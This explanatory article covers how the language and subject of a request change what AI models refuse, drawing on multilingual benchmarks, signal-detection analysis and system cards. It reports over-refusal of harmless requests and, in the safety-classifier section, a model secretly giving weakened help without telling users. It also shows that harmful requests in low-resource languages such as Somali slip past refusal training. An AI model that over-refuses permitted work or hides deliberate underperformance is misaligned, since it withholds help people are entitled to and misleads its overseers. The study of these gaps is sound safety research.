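# How language and subject matter change what AI models refuse

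## What is a refusal threshold?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, mostly to keep them from helping with crime, violence or self-harm. A model may refuse a request in one language but not in another. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, refuses a request for help with a cyberattack when the user writes in English, but usually does not when the user writes in Somali.

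In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave Llama 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, after a native speaker had verified the translations. Llama refused all 100 in English and 7 in Somali. The refusal gap, the difference between refusal rates for the same harmful requests in two languages, was therefore 93 percentage points. Of the 93 Somali responses that weren't refusals, only 12 did any part of what the request asked. The other 81 were off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language, and Dahir labelled them "unclear".

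A refusal is a response that declines to do what the request asks. Compliance is a response that does it, wholly or in part. Deflection avoids the request without openly declining it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models shifted towards deflection when they withheld political help in Chinese. Over-refusal, the opposite fault to harmful compliance, is the refusal of a harmless request.

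A refusal threshold is the level of apparent harmfulness above which a model refuses a request. A natural explanation of the Somali result is that each language has its own threshold and the model is stricter in English because the Somali threshold is higher. That may be right, but a count of refused harmful requests is not enough to establish it.

### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It learns to refuse in post-training, the later and much shorter phase in which developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests paired with the responses they want, and adjust its weights to make each word of those responses more probable. If some of the requests are harmful and the wanted response is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*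 (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that if about 5% of the training pairs are of this kind, that is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic requests. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

The model learns its refusal threshold from examples rather than having one written into it, and it can generalise from the wrong features of those examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to cues that harmful training requests share with innocent ones. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" look alarming in a safety data set but are routine in database code. The form of the training response also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models that learned from explanations of why a request is objectionable refused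 fewer harmless requests than models that learned from refusal statements, across training sets with 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

If the cues are English words, a request in another language may not contain them. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given neutral sentence templates about demographic groups and refused 169 times in English but never in Swahili. These were over-refusals, so the Swahili behaviour was better. The study suggests that the model was matching English surface patterns, though its authors could not inspect the model to check. Many commercial products also run a safety classifier, a separate system that screens requests or responses and can block them whatever the main model would do.

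### How researchers measure refusal

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. Serious tests therefore include a set of harmless requests as well, and report a refusal rate for each set. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse certain requests for political persuasion. The model also became better at refusing harmful requests on other subjects, but it refused more harmless ones too. A test with only harmful requests would have shown only the improvement. Frontier developers also report results for both kinds of request. Anthropic, for example, gives figures for Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests and on over-refusal of harmless ones.

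To compare refusals across languages, researchers need the same requests in each language, which usually means translating them. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a data set called PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to translate English collections of harmful and harmless instructions into 13 languages. They checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each language.

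Studies like these sort languages by resource level, which is how much text in a language is available for training. Developers seldom publish their training data, so Aziz and colleagues estimate resource level from each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages with a share above 1% are high-resource (English, Russian, Japanese), those with 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource (Arabic, Hindi, Thai), and those below 0.1% are low-resource (Swahili, Khmer, Yoruba).

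Testing three models on all those requests produces about 74,000 responses, far too many for people to read. Researchers usually use an LLM judge instead, a language model that labels another model's responses, for example as refusal or compliance. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and compared its labels with human labels on 600 responses. The labels matched on 92.5% of them, and the judge more often mislabeled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse. Wang and colleagues instead translated each response back into English and gave it to an English-language judge.

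Refusal rates describe only a model's output. With open models, researchers can also read activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. At any one layer, each word or word fragment has a list of a few thousand activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A harmfulness direction is a direction in this space along which harmful and harmless requests differ on average, and researchers find it by comparing the two groups' activations. A request's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along that direction. A refusal direction is one along which increasing or decreasing the activations changes whether the model refuses. A learned step called routing may connect the two by turning a recognised subject or harm into a particular kind of response.

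### The threshold model

The simplest account of how these pieces fit together gives each request x a single score s(x), higher for requests that look more harmful to the model. The model then refuses with probability

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(s(x) − T)))

where T is the threshold and b the steepness. When s(x) equals T, the exponential is 1 and the model refuses half the time. With b = 2, a request one unit above the threshold meets with refusal 88% of the time and a request one unit below it 12% of the time. As b grows, the curve approaches a step: the model refuses everything above T and nothing below.

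Language could affect this formula in three ways. It could move T. It could change the scores, so that a translated request scores as milder than the original. Or it could lower b, which would make the decision noisier, so the model would allow more requests above the threshold and refuse more below it.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, fitted the same curve to a different decision. They asked 44 open models, yes or no, whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and computed by rule how much the tool would help. They found that steepness and crossing point were separate properties. Two releases of the same Mistral model, identical in size, crossed one half at +2.18 and −1.10 on a scale from −3 to +3, and in four models further training moved the crossing point with no significant change in steepness. A simple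 step predicted held-out answers as well as the smooth curve did, so the curve shouldn't be taken too literally. The models responded to whether a tool would help but hardly at all to how much. Whether refusal is similarly abrupt or more graded would have to be tested separately.

### A worked example

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study decisions made on noisy evidence, shows why the harmless requests matter so much. In an example with invented numbers, a model's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and its scores for harmful requests follow another with the same spread but a higher mean. The harmless mean is zero, everything is measured in standard deviations, and b is so large that the model refuses exactly those requests that score above T.

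In English the model refuses 5% of harmless requests. In a normal distribution, 5% of cases lie more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is at 1.64. The model also refuses 90% of harmful requests. In a normal distribution, 90% of cases lie above a point 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the harmful mean is 1.28 above the threshold, at 2.93 (the sum before rounding).

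If the model refuses only 60% of harmful requests in a second language, the same reasoning puts the harmful mean just 0.25 above the threshold. The refusal rate on harmless requests shows which of the two moved. If the model now refuses only 0.4% of harmless requests, the threshold has risen to about 2.67 and the harmful mean is still 2.93. If it still refuses 5%, the threshold is still 1.64 and the harmful mean has fallen to 1.90.

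| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Threshold | Harmful mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 5% | 1.64 | 2.93 |
| Second language, higher threshold | 60% | 0.4% | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| Second language, poorer separation | 60% | 5% | 1.64 | 1.90 |

A refusal rate on harmful requests cannot by itself show that a threshold moved. A model with the higher threshold distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as it did in English, but has become more permissive. A model with poorer separation refuses harmless requests as often as before, but harmful ones no longer stand out as clearly. Both changes can also happen together. If the model refused 2% of harmless requests, both the threshold and the harmful mean would have moved.

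The refusal rate on harmless requests is hard to measure because it is usually small. In a sample of 500 harmless requests, a rate of 0.4% means two refusals and a rate of 5% means 25, so the two are easy to tell apart. But in a sample of 50, a model with a true rate of 5% will refuse none about one time in thirteen.

There is also a trap in the standard formulas. Writing H for the refusal rate on harmful requests, F for the rate on harmless ones, and z for the function that turns a rate into standard deviations, signal detection theory defines

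d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ is the distance between the two means and measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the means, and a higher c means the model is less ready to refuse. In the English example, c is 0.18. In the second language, where separation is poorer, c rises to 0.70 even though the threshold is still 1.64, because the lower harmful mean also lowers the midpoint. A rise in c is good evidence of a change in the threshold only when d′ has held steady.

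That condition holds for at least one influence on refusal. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The mean c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing harmful requests and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering directly, and the difference was in the same direction for every model. Making the prompts more explicit also lowered c, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones would raise refusal of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusal of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The 13 models included three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each of these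 was tested on 30 requests or fewer.

When the language changes, a higher threshold alone is a poor fit to the average refusal rates. Aziz and colleagues, averaging over Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, where refusal of harmless requests averaged 9.8%. If a higher threshold were the only cause, then under the assumptions of the worked example, refusal of harmless requests would have had to fall from around 50% to 9.8%, but it was low in both groups of languages. This calculation is rough because it pools unlike models and languages.

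Models sometimes refuse more in other languages than in English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma-3-27B's odds of refusing a harmful request were 3.6 times as high in Telugu as in English, and its odds of refusing a harmless request were 13 times as high. The second figure is imprecise because the model so rarely refused harmless requests in English. A lower refusal threshold in Telugu would produce both increases.

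### Behavioural and internal thresholds

Higher scores would also produce this result. In the earlier example, the threshold rose from 1.64 to 2.67 in the second language. If the threshold had instead stayed at 1.64 and every score, for harmful and harmless requests alike, had fallen by 1.03, the harmless mean would be −1.03 and the harmful mean 1.90. The model would still refuse 60% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones, as it did with the raised threshold. Measuring both refusal rates, even with many more tests, can't separate the two explanations, because the rates depend only on where the threshold lies relative to the scores.

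Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity for decades. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated people judging whether a line was long or short under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The simulated observers applied one fixed rule, calling a line long if it looked longer than 6 cm, and the tails changed only how long the lines looked. The standard formulas still showed a change in bias and none in d′, which would have led many researchers to conclude that the observers had changed their rule.

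Measuring response times as well as choices can separate a change in the evidence from a change in how much evidence an answer requires, which choices alone cannot do. In *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018) had six people judge faces as happy or sad after staring at a strongly happy or sad one, which makes a neutral face look like the opposite. They fitted one model of the decision to both the choices and the response times. Most of the shift in judgements came from a change in the sensory evidence, but some came from people needing less evidence for one answer than for the other.

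For open language models, activations can supply the second measurement, which lets researchers distinguish two kinds of threshold. A behavioural threshold is the cut-off inferred from refusal rates, and its position is always relative to the model's scores for harmless requests. An internal threshold is the value of s(x), read from the activations, at which the model is as likely to refuse as not. To compare internal thresholds, a researcher plots the refusal rate against s(x) separately for English and Somali. If both curves cross one half at the same score but the Somali requests score lower, the scores have fallen and the internal threshold has not moved. If the Somali curve crosses at a higher score, Somali requests must appear more harmful to the model before it refuses them. However, if refusal also depends on something in the activations that s(x) leaves out, and this varies with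 language, the Somali curve will shift as if the threshold had risen.

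## How much does refusal change with the language of the request?

Studies from 2023 and 2024, which Dahir reviews, found that models answered harmful requests more often in low-resource languages. Newer tests mostly find the same tendency, but its size varies widely between models. On the same requests, the gap in refusal rates between English and Somali was 93 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 for Gemma-2-9B. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model released in February 2026, results on harmful requests differed by less than one point across seven languages, none of them low-resource. Some models also refuse more requests in other languages than in English, including some harmless ones.

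### Somali

Besides Llama, Dahir tested three other small open models on the same 100 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, two public English collections. In both languages, the system prompt was the same English sentence telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses. The ranges in brackets below are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far off each rate could be with only 100 requests. The last column comes from a separate set of 50 harmless Somali requests.

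| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Harmless refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (96–100) | 7% (3–12) | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% (96–100) | 60% (50–70) | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% (92–99) | 25% (17–34) | 4% | 71% | 12% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% (75–90) | 5% (1–10) | 4% | 91% | 34% |

These gaps are too large to be explained by chance. Even the smallest, Gemma's, has a confidence interval of 31 to 50 points. Gemma refused 40 of the requests in English but not in Somali. There were no requests it refused only in Somali.

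Compliance rose much less than refusal fell. It went from 0% to 12% for Llama and from 0% to 10% for Gemma, stayed at 4% for Qwen, and fell from 17% to 4% for Aya, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere. Dahir read the 30 Somali responses that counted as compliance and found only nine coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma, the model with the smallest refusal gap.

Among the Somali responses that clearly refused or complied, 25 of Qwen's 29 were refusals (86%), only 10 points below its English rate. Gemma's rate was also 86%, but only 7 of Llama's 19 were refusals. This count favors the models, because a model may respond clearly mainly to the requests it understands best. But it suggests that Qwen's 71-point gap across all responses comes mostly from failing to write intelligible Somali, while Llama's gap partly has another cause.

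Most of the models also struggled with harmless requests in Somali. Llama answered 90% of them mainly in Somali, but only 6% of its answers were on topic. The on-topic share was zero for Qwen, 22% for Aya and 62% for Gemma. A model that can't answer an ordinary question in Somali will often fail to produce a recognisable refusal too. Refusing seems to take less Somali than answering does, though, since Qwen refused a quarter of the harmful requests but gave no on-topic answers to the harmless ones.

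Aya had the strangest results in Somali, refusing 34% of the harmless requests and 5% of the harmful ones. At face value, its refusals were not a response to harm. Some of this may come from the labelling, because Dahir labelled the responses to harmless requests by hand, whereas the judge put generic deflections of harmful requests in the "unclear" group rather than counting them as refusals.

Dahir ran no harmless requests in English, so these figures can't show whether, in Somali, the models have a higher threshold for refusing or are worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Two features of the test may also have widened the gaps. The models may have been trained on the English requests, or close copies of them, but almost certainly not on the Somali translations. And three of the four models ran in a compressed form that stores each weight in about four bits, which may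 damage their Somali more than their English.

### South Asian languages

A wider test found the opposite problem with refusals. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 requests about topics such as caste, religion, health and politics in India, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. The requests included 125 harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Ten models answered every request in every language, and GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

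Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model from the French company Mistral, refused 77 of 125 harmless requests in Punjabi (61.6%). It refused 30.4% in Bengali, 24.0% in Odia, and at most 21.6% in each of the other nine languages. The requests were the same in every language, so the choice of language alone could roughly triple this model's over-refusal. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels less in Punjabi than in any other language except Nepali, so the 61.6% figure may be off.

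Rates like these were unusual. Six of the other seven entries in the top ten are for Qwen1.5-7B, another small and fairly old model, and the seventh is for Llama 4, which refused 23.2% of harmless requests in Telugu. Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini refused the fewest. The study shows that over-refusal differs between South Asian languages, but it gives no English rates, so it can't show how far the rate in any of these languages exceeds the rate in English. Gemma-3-27B provides more direct evidence on that comparison, because its odds of refusing harmless requests were much higher in Telugu than in English.

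A high refusal rate did not guarantee safe responses. Across all requests and languages, Mistral had the highest refusal rate of the ten models, 35.3%, yet 45.5% of its responses were unsafe. Grok-3 refused 12.4% of requests, and only 1% of its responses were unsafe. The comparison is rough because the judge could label an appropriate refusal of a harmful request as "safe", so the refusal rates may leave out some refusals. Still, Mistral seems to distinguish poorly between harmful and harmless requests, since it often refused harmless ones and often gave unsafe answers. Lowering its threshold for refusal would reduce the unsafe answers but also make it refuse more harmless requests.

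Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report that a model's responses to a given request had the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. A model can be fairly consistent and still score this low, because all 12 labels must match. If it gave its usual kind of response 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, all 12 would match only about one time in eight. The 12.8% figure also covers all four labels, so much of the disagreement has nothing to do with refusal.

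### Frontier models

The differences Anthropic reports for its own models are far smaller. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing before release, gives results for harmful and harmless requests on 15 sensitive topics in seven languages. For harmful requests, it reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm. This is close to a refusal rate, but it also counts responses that steer the user towards something safe. The table compares Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and cheaper model.

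| Language | Opus 4.6: no harmful help | Opus 4.6: harmless refused | Sonnet 4.5: no harmful help | Sonnet 4.5: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% | 98.60% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% | 98.19% | 0.07% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% | 97.34% | 0.14% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% | 98.46% | 0.09% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% | 97.92% | 0.13% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% | 97.09% | 0.08% |
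| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% | 98.04% | 0.06% |

For Opus 4.6, the gap between the best and worst languages is 0.76 percentage points on harmful requests and 0.74 on harmless ones. The model does worst in English on harmful requests, the reverse of the usual pattern. The difference hardly matters in absolute terms, but the model gave harmful help about seven times as often in English (0.89% of harmful requests) as in Arabic (0.13%).

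The language of the request affects the two models differently. Sonnet 4.5 handled both harmful and harmless requests better in English than in any other language, so it may separate the two less well outside English. Opus 4.6 was safer in Arabic than in English but also refused three times as many harmless requests, so it may be readier to refuse in Arabic. Signal detection measures support both interpretations if a response without harmful help counts as a refusal. Between English and Korean, Sonnet 4.5's d′ (how well it separates harmful from harmless requests) falls from 5.55 to 5.05, while its c (lower when a model is readier to refuse) barely moves, from 0.58 to 0.63. Between English and Arabic, Opus 4.6's d′ rises slightly, from 5.05 to 5.30, while its c falls from 0.15 to −0.36. Opus 4.5, the model before it, has almost the same fall in c.

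These values are rough, because a rate of 0.04% rests on very few refusals, the normal curve is least reliable so far out in its tails, and the results by language have no error bars. Still, the contrast is a reason not to speak of a single "effect of language", since refusal rates can shift in different directions from English even for two models from the same company.

These results also don't rule out an effect of language in the most advanced models. Anthropic describes the tests as saturated, meaning that recent models score so close to the maximum that differences are hard to see. The company built a harder version with 140,000 requests but ran it only in English. None of the seven languages tested is comparable to Somali.

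Later results fit the same pattern without adding much detail. According to *Section 8*, a third party's summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model showed minimal differences between the same seven languages on harmful requests and almost no over-refusal in any of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, combines all seven languages in its main results. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses to harmful requests gave no harmful help. If each language had the same number of requests, that average could come from six languages at 96% and one at about 87%. The overall refusal rate for harmless requests was 0%, so the languages could hardly have differed there.

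With the system prompt from Anthropic's Claude app, Fable 5.1's figure for harmful requests rose by nearly five points, to 99.53%. That increase is more than six times the gap between Opus 4.6's highest- and lowest-scoring languages. The comparison is loose because the models and test sets differ, but it suggests that for well-resourced languages, a developer's instructions can matter more than the user's language.

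### How well does resource level predict refusal?

In small open models, the language of a harmful request predicts refusal quite well on average. In the 23-language study by Aziz and colleagues, models refused about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. A study of European languages found a similar trend across a much narrower range of languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 languages and measured how often the responses were harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 2.0% of responses were harmful in the six languages they class as high-resource, compared with 18.5% in the six they class as low-resource.

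"Low-resource" is relative here, since the lower group includes Polish and Czech, which both have far more text online than Somali. The rates also measure something different from Dahir's. An incoherent answer is neither a refusal nor harmful, so it would count as a failure in a test that measures refusals but not in one that measures harmful answers.

The table gives the share of responses that were harmful. Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran the smaller model on RTP-LX, an existing multilingual test of toxic language, and the middle column gives those results.

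| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, new test | Llama-3.1-8B, RTP-LX | Llama-3.1-70B, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| German | 0.7% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| French | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Italian | 2.9% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Spanish | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Portuguese | 3.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Slovak | 12.2% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Czech | 13.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
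| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 9.0% | 4.9% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |

Polish looks like an exception on the new test, where the smaller model gave fewer harmful responses in Polish than in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese. On RTP-LX, Polish fits the pattern, and results are worse in every language in the lower group than in any language in the upper group. Language models wrote the new test's requests separately in each language instead of translating a single set, so the Polish requests may have been easier to refuse. Because the requests differ, none of the test's differences between languages is strictly a difference in refusal.

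Much of the trend disappears with the larger model. The worst rate falls from 34.6% in Latvian to 7.4% in Slovenian, and English now does no better than Polish and slightly worse than Czech and Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which gave harmful responses to no more than 2% of requests. It almost always replied with the same English refusal, whatever the language of the request. Some users may not be able to read that refusal, but a model that responds this way doesn't need to write the user's language to refuse, so it avoids the garbled responses that made up most of the Somali gap.

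A language's resource level predicts over-refusal much less reliably. Hindi is among the best-resourced South Asian languages in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study, but Qwen1.5-7B refused more harmless requests in Hindi (33.6%) than in any of the others. In the English and Swahili comparison, all of GPT-5.2's over-refusals were in English. Low-resource languages usually have low refusal rates when every request is harmful, but Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found high refusal rates in lower-resource languages such as Odia and Punjabi across all of their requests, about a quarter of which were harmless.

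Resource level also cannot explain why models differ on the same language. Somali's share of the web is the same for every model, yet refusal rates for the same harmful Somali requests ranged from 5% for Aya to 60% for Gemma. That 55-point spread is wider than the average 44-point difference between high- and low-resource languages in the study by Aziz and colleagues.

Differences in how the models divide up text might explain the spread. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they split text into smaller pieces if its language was rare in the data used to design the tokens. Dahir counted about 1.09 tokens per English word in all four models, but between 2.20 and 2.51 per Somali word. Gemma used the fewest tokens per Somali word and refused the most, as this explanation predicts, but Aya used the second fewest and refused the least.

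Post-training may affect refusal in a language more than that language's share of the web does. That share mostly affects how well a model learns to read and write the language, whereas developers can choose refusal examples in any mix of languages. Broad multilingual training is not enough by itself. Cohere built Aya for 23 languages, but Somali was not one of them, and Aya's refusals did not carry over to Somali.

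## How much does refusal change with the subject of the request?

For some frontier models, the subject of a harmful request affects refusal far more than its language. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, on harmful requests in seven languages. In each language, between 97.5% and 98.1% of the responses gave no harmful help. But the model responded badly to more than 25% of the requests about illegal and controlled substances, compared with 0.13% of those about child sexual abuse and exploitation.

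Developers deliberately make models refuse more on some subjects, by writing stricter policies for them and running safety classifiers that block particular kinds of request. Other differences between subjects come from the mix of training examples, and the developer may not know about them. Refusal rates alone don't show whether the developer intended a difference.

### Written policies

Anthropic publishes a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of its models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec containing principles, rules and examples. Such documents affect what models refuse because developers use them to decide which responses to reward in training.

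The rules that companies write for their models leave many cases open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. They measured how much the responses of 12 models from four companies differed. Three LLM judges also checked the responses of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five broke the spec on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

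Some of these failures came from contradictions in the spec. When a request has both a dangerous use and a legitimate one, answering may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions. Other refusals went beyond the spec. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec tells them to present any point of view on request. Any two judge models reached the same verdict on only about 70% of responses. If capable models can't agree on what a spec requires, training on it is unlikely to produce one clear threshold for each subject.

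### Training examples

Few developers publish the examples that teach a model to refuse, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Tulu-3-8B, a small open model, so its refusals can be compared with its training data. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's safety data covers 36 topics. Only 16 of them concern harms such as fraud, misinformation or invasion of privacy. The other 20 include incomplete requests, requests for things the model can't produce, and questions that treat it as a person. A model may therefore refuse a whole class of requests that don't look harmful, and a harmfulness threshold can't explain those refusals.

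Rager and colleagues built an automated search for refused topics and tested whether it could recover the 36 topics. It found 83% of them, while asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77%, a difference of only two topics. Both methods found all 16 harmful topics, and everything they missed was in the other group.

The search was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B further. DeepSeek's model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which direct questioning had not revealed. Llama did not refuse requests on those subjects, so the refusals must have come from the later training.

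The American company Perplexity then trained a version of DeepSeek's model to remove the censorship. At full precision, this version refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics. When Rager and colleagues tested a compressed copy, which stored each weight in eight bits, it refused all ten. Perplexity had been running the compressed version in its public service without noticing the problem, which it later fixed. This result strengthens the concern about Dahir's Somali tests, in which three of the four models were compressed even further.

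Researchers usually can't tell from a search of this kind whether a refusal was intended. Training examples about one subject can affect refusals on others. For example, after Qwen3-8B was trained to refuse some requests for political persuasion, it refused harmless requests on other subjects more often. Researchers need the training data to trace a refusal to its source.

### Safety classifiers

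With a safety classifier, the developer can choose a threshold for each subject directly. Suppose the classifier estimates that a request is harmful with probability p. Let L be the cost of answering a harmful request and M the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering then has an expected cost of pL, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)M. Blocking is the better choice when

p > M / (M + L)

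If answering a harmful request is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block every request that is more than 20% likely to be harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, as it might be for biological weapons, the threshold falls to 1%. About 99 in 100 requests just above that threshold are harmless, so a classifier that blocks many harmless requests may be working as its developer intended.

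Anthropic made this kind of choice for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers that look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its responses). When a classifier detects one, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

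Outside testers got much higher figures than Anthropic. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news report, says the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's. If 4% of sessions involve a blocked subject and the classifiers catch them all, the overall refusal rate is 4% and the rate for that subject is 100%.

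It is also debatable whether these were refusals. Fable 5 did not answer, but the user got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Vals AI published two sets of scores, accepting the substitute answers in one and counting them as failures in the other. Researchers who read only the final response could record compliance where the classifier had blocked Fable 5.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also at first gave deliberately weakened help with building highly capable AI, without telling users. Counting refusals would not have detected this limit. Anthropic later called hidden safeguards the wrong tradeoff, in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company added that visible safeguards are easier to get around, so they have to catch more harmless requests to be as secure.

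Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 distinguish more finely between cybersecurity requests. They allow a user to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. They block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch but more than Claude Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at cyberattacks than Opus 5. In the formula, a more capable model has a higher L, so its threshold should be lower even for the same request.

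### Claude models without the classifiers

The main safety tests in the Fable 5.1 system card cover 16 policy areas and leave out the classifiers, so they measure the model's own behavior. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% overall on harmful requests, down from 96.34% for Opus 5. Illegal substances accounted for most of the drop, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of requests, the score for illegal substances must have fallen by at least 13 percentage points.

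Anthropic describes a typical failure, in which the model declined to give a drug dose but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. The response was graded as harmful even though it refused what the user asked for. Many such responses also discouraged drug use. Some of the drop may therefore come from what the model added after refusing, rather than from a greater willingness to comply.

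The card gives separate results for three subjects. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests on any of them, so the last column shows only the results with the Claude app's system prompt.

| Subject | No harmful help, no system prompt | No harmful help, Claude app | Harmless refused, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 0.17% |
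| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 0.45% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | 99.43% | 0% |

The system prompt helped most on the subjects where the model had done worst. Overall, it also slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, as a lower refusal threshold would. For disordered eating, however, the score on harmful requests rose by nearly four points and the model still refused no harmless ones. Either the model became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or the harmless requests were too mild for a lower threshold to affect them.

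Mythos Preview had already been weak on illegal substances. More than 25% of its responses on that subject were bad, compared with less than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes almost all of the difference between the models' overall scores (97.84% for Mythos Preview and 99.27% for Opus 4.6) to this subject, which it had just added to the tests. On a harder English test without drug requests, the two models scored almost the same, at 99.14% and 99.19%.

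Raising the refusal threshold by the same amount for every subject would not explain these results. With the normal curves from the earlier worked example, bad responses can rise from under 5% to over 25% only if the threshold moves by at least 0.97 standard deviations. On child safety, where Opus 4.6 scored 99.86%, the same shift would have lowered Mythos Preview's score to about 97.8%, but Mythos Preview scored 99.87%.

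Mythos Preview was more permissive than Opus 4.6 about drugs but stricter about politics. In a test of requests from opposing political positions, Mythos Preview refused 13.5% and Opus 4.6 refused 4.0%. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects in general, Mythos Preview refused 0.06% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.71%. It therefore makes little sense to describe either model as having one refusal threshold.

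### Do models refuse the same subjects?

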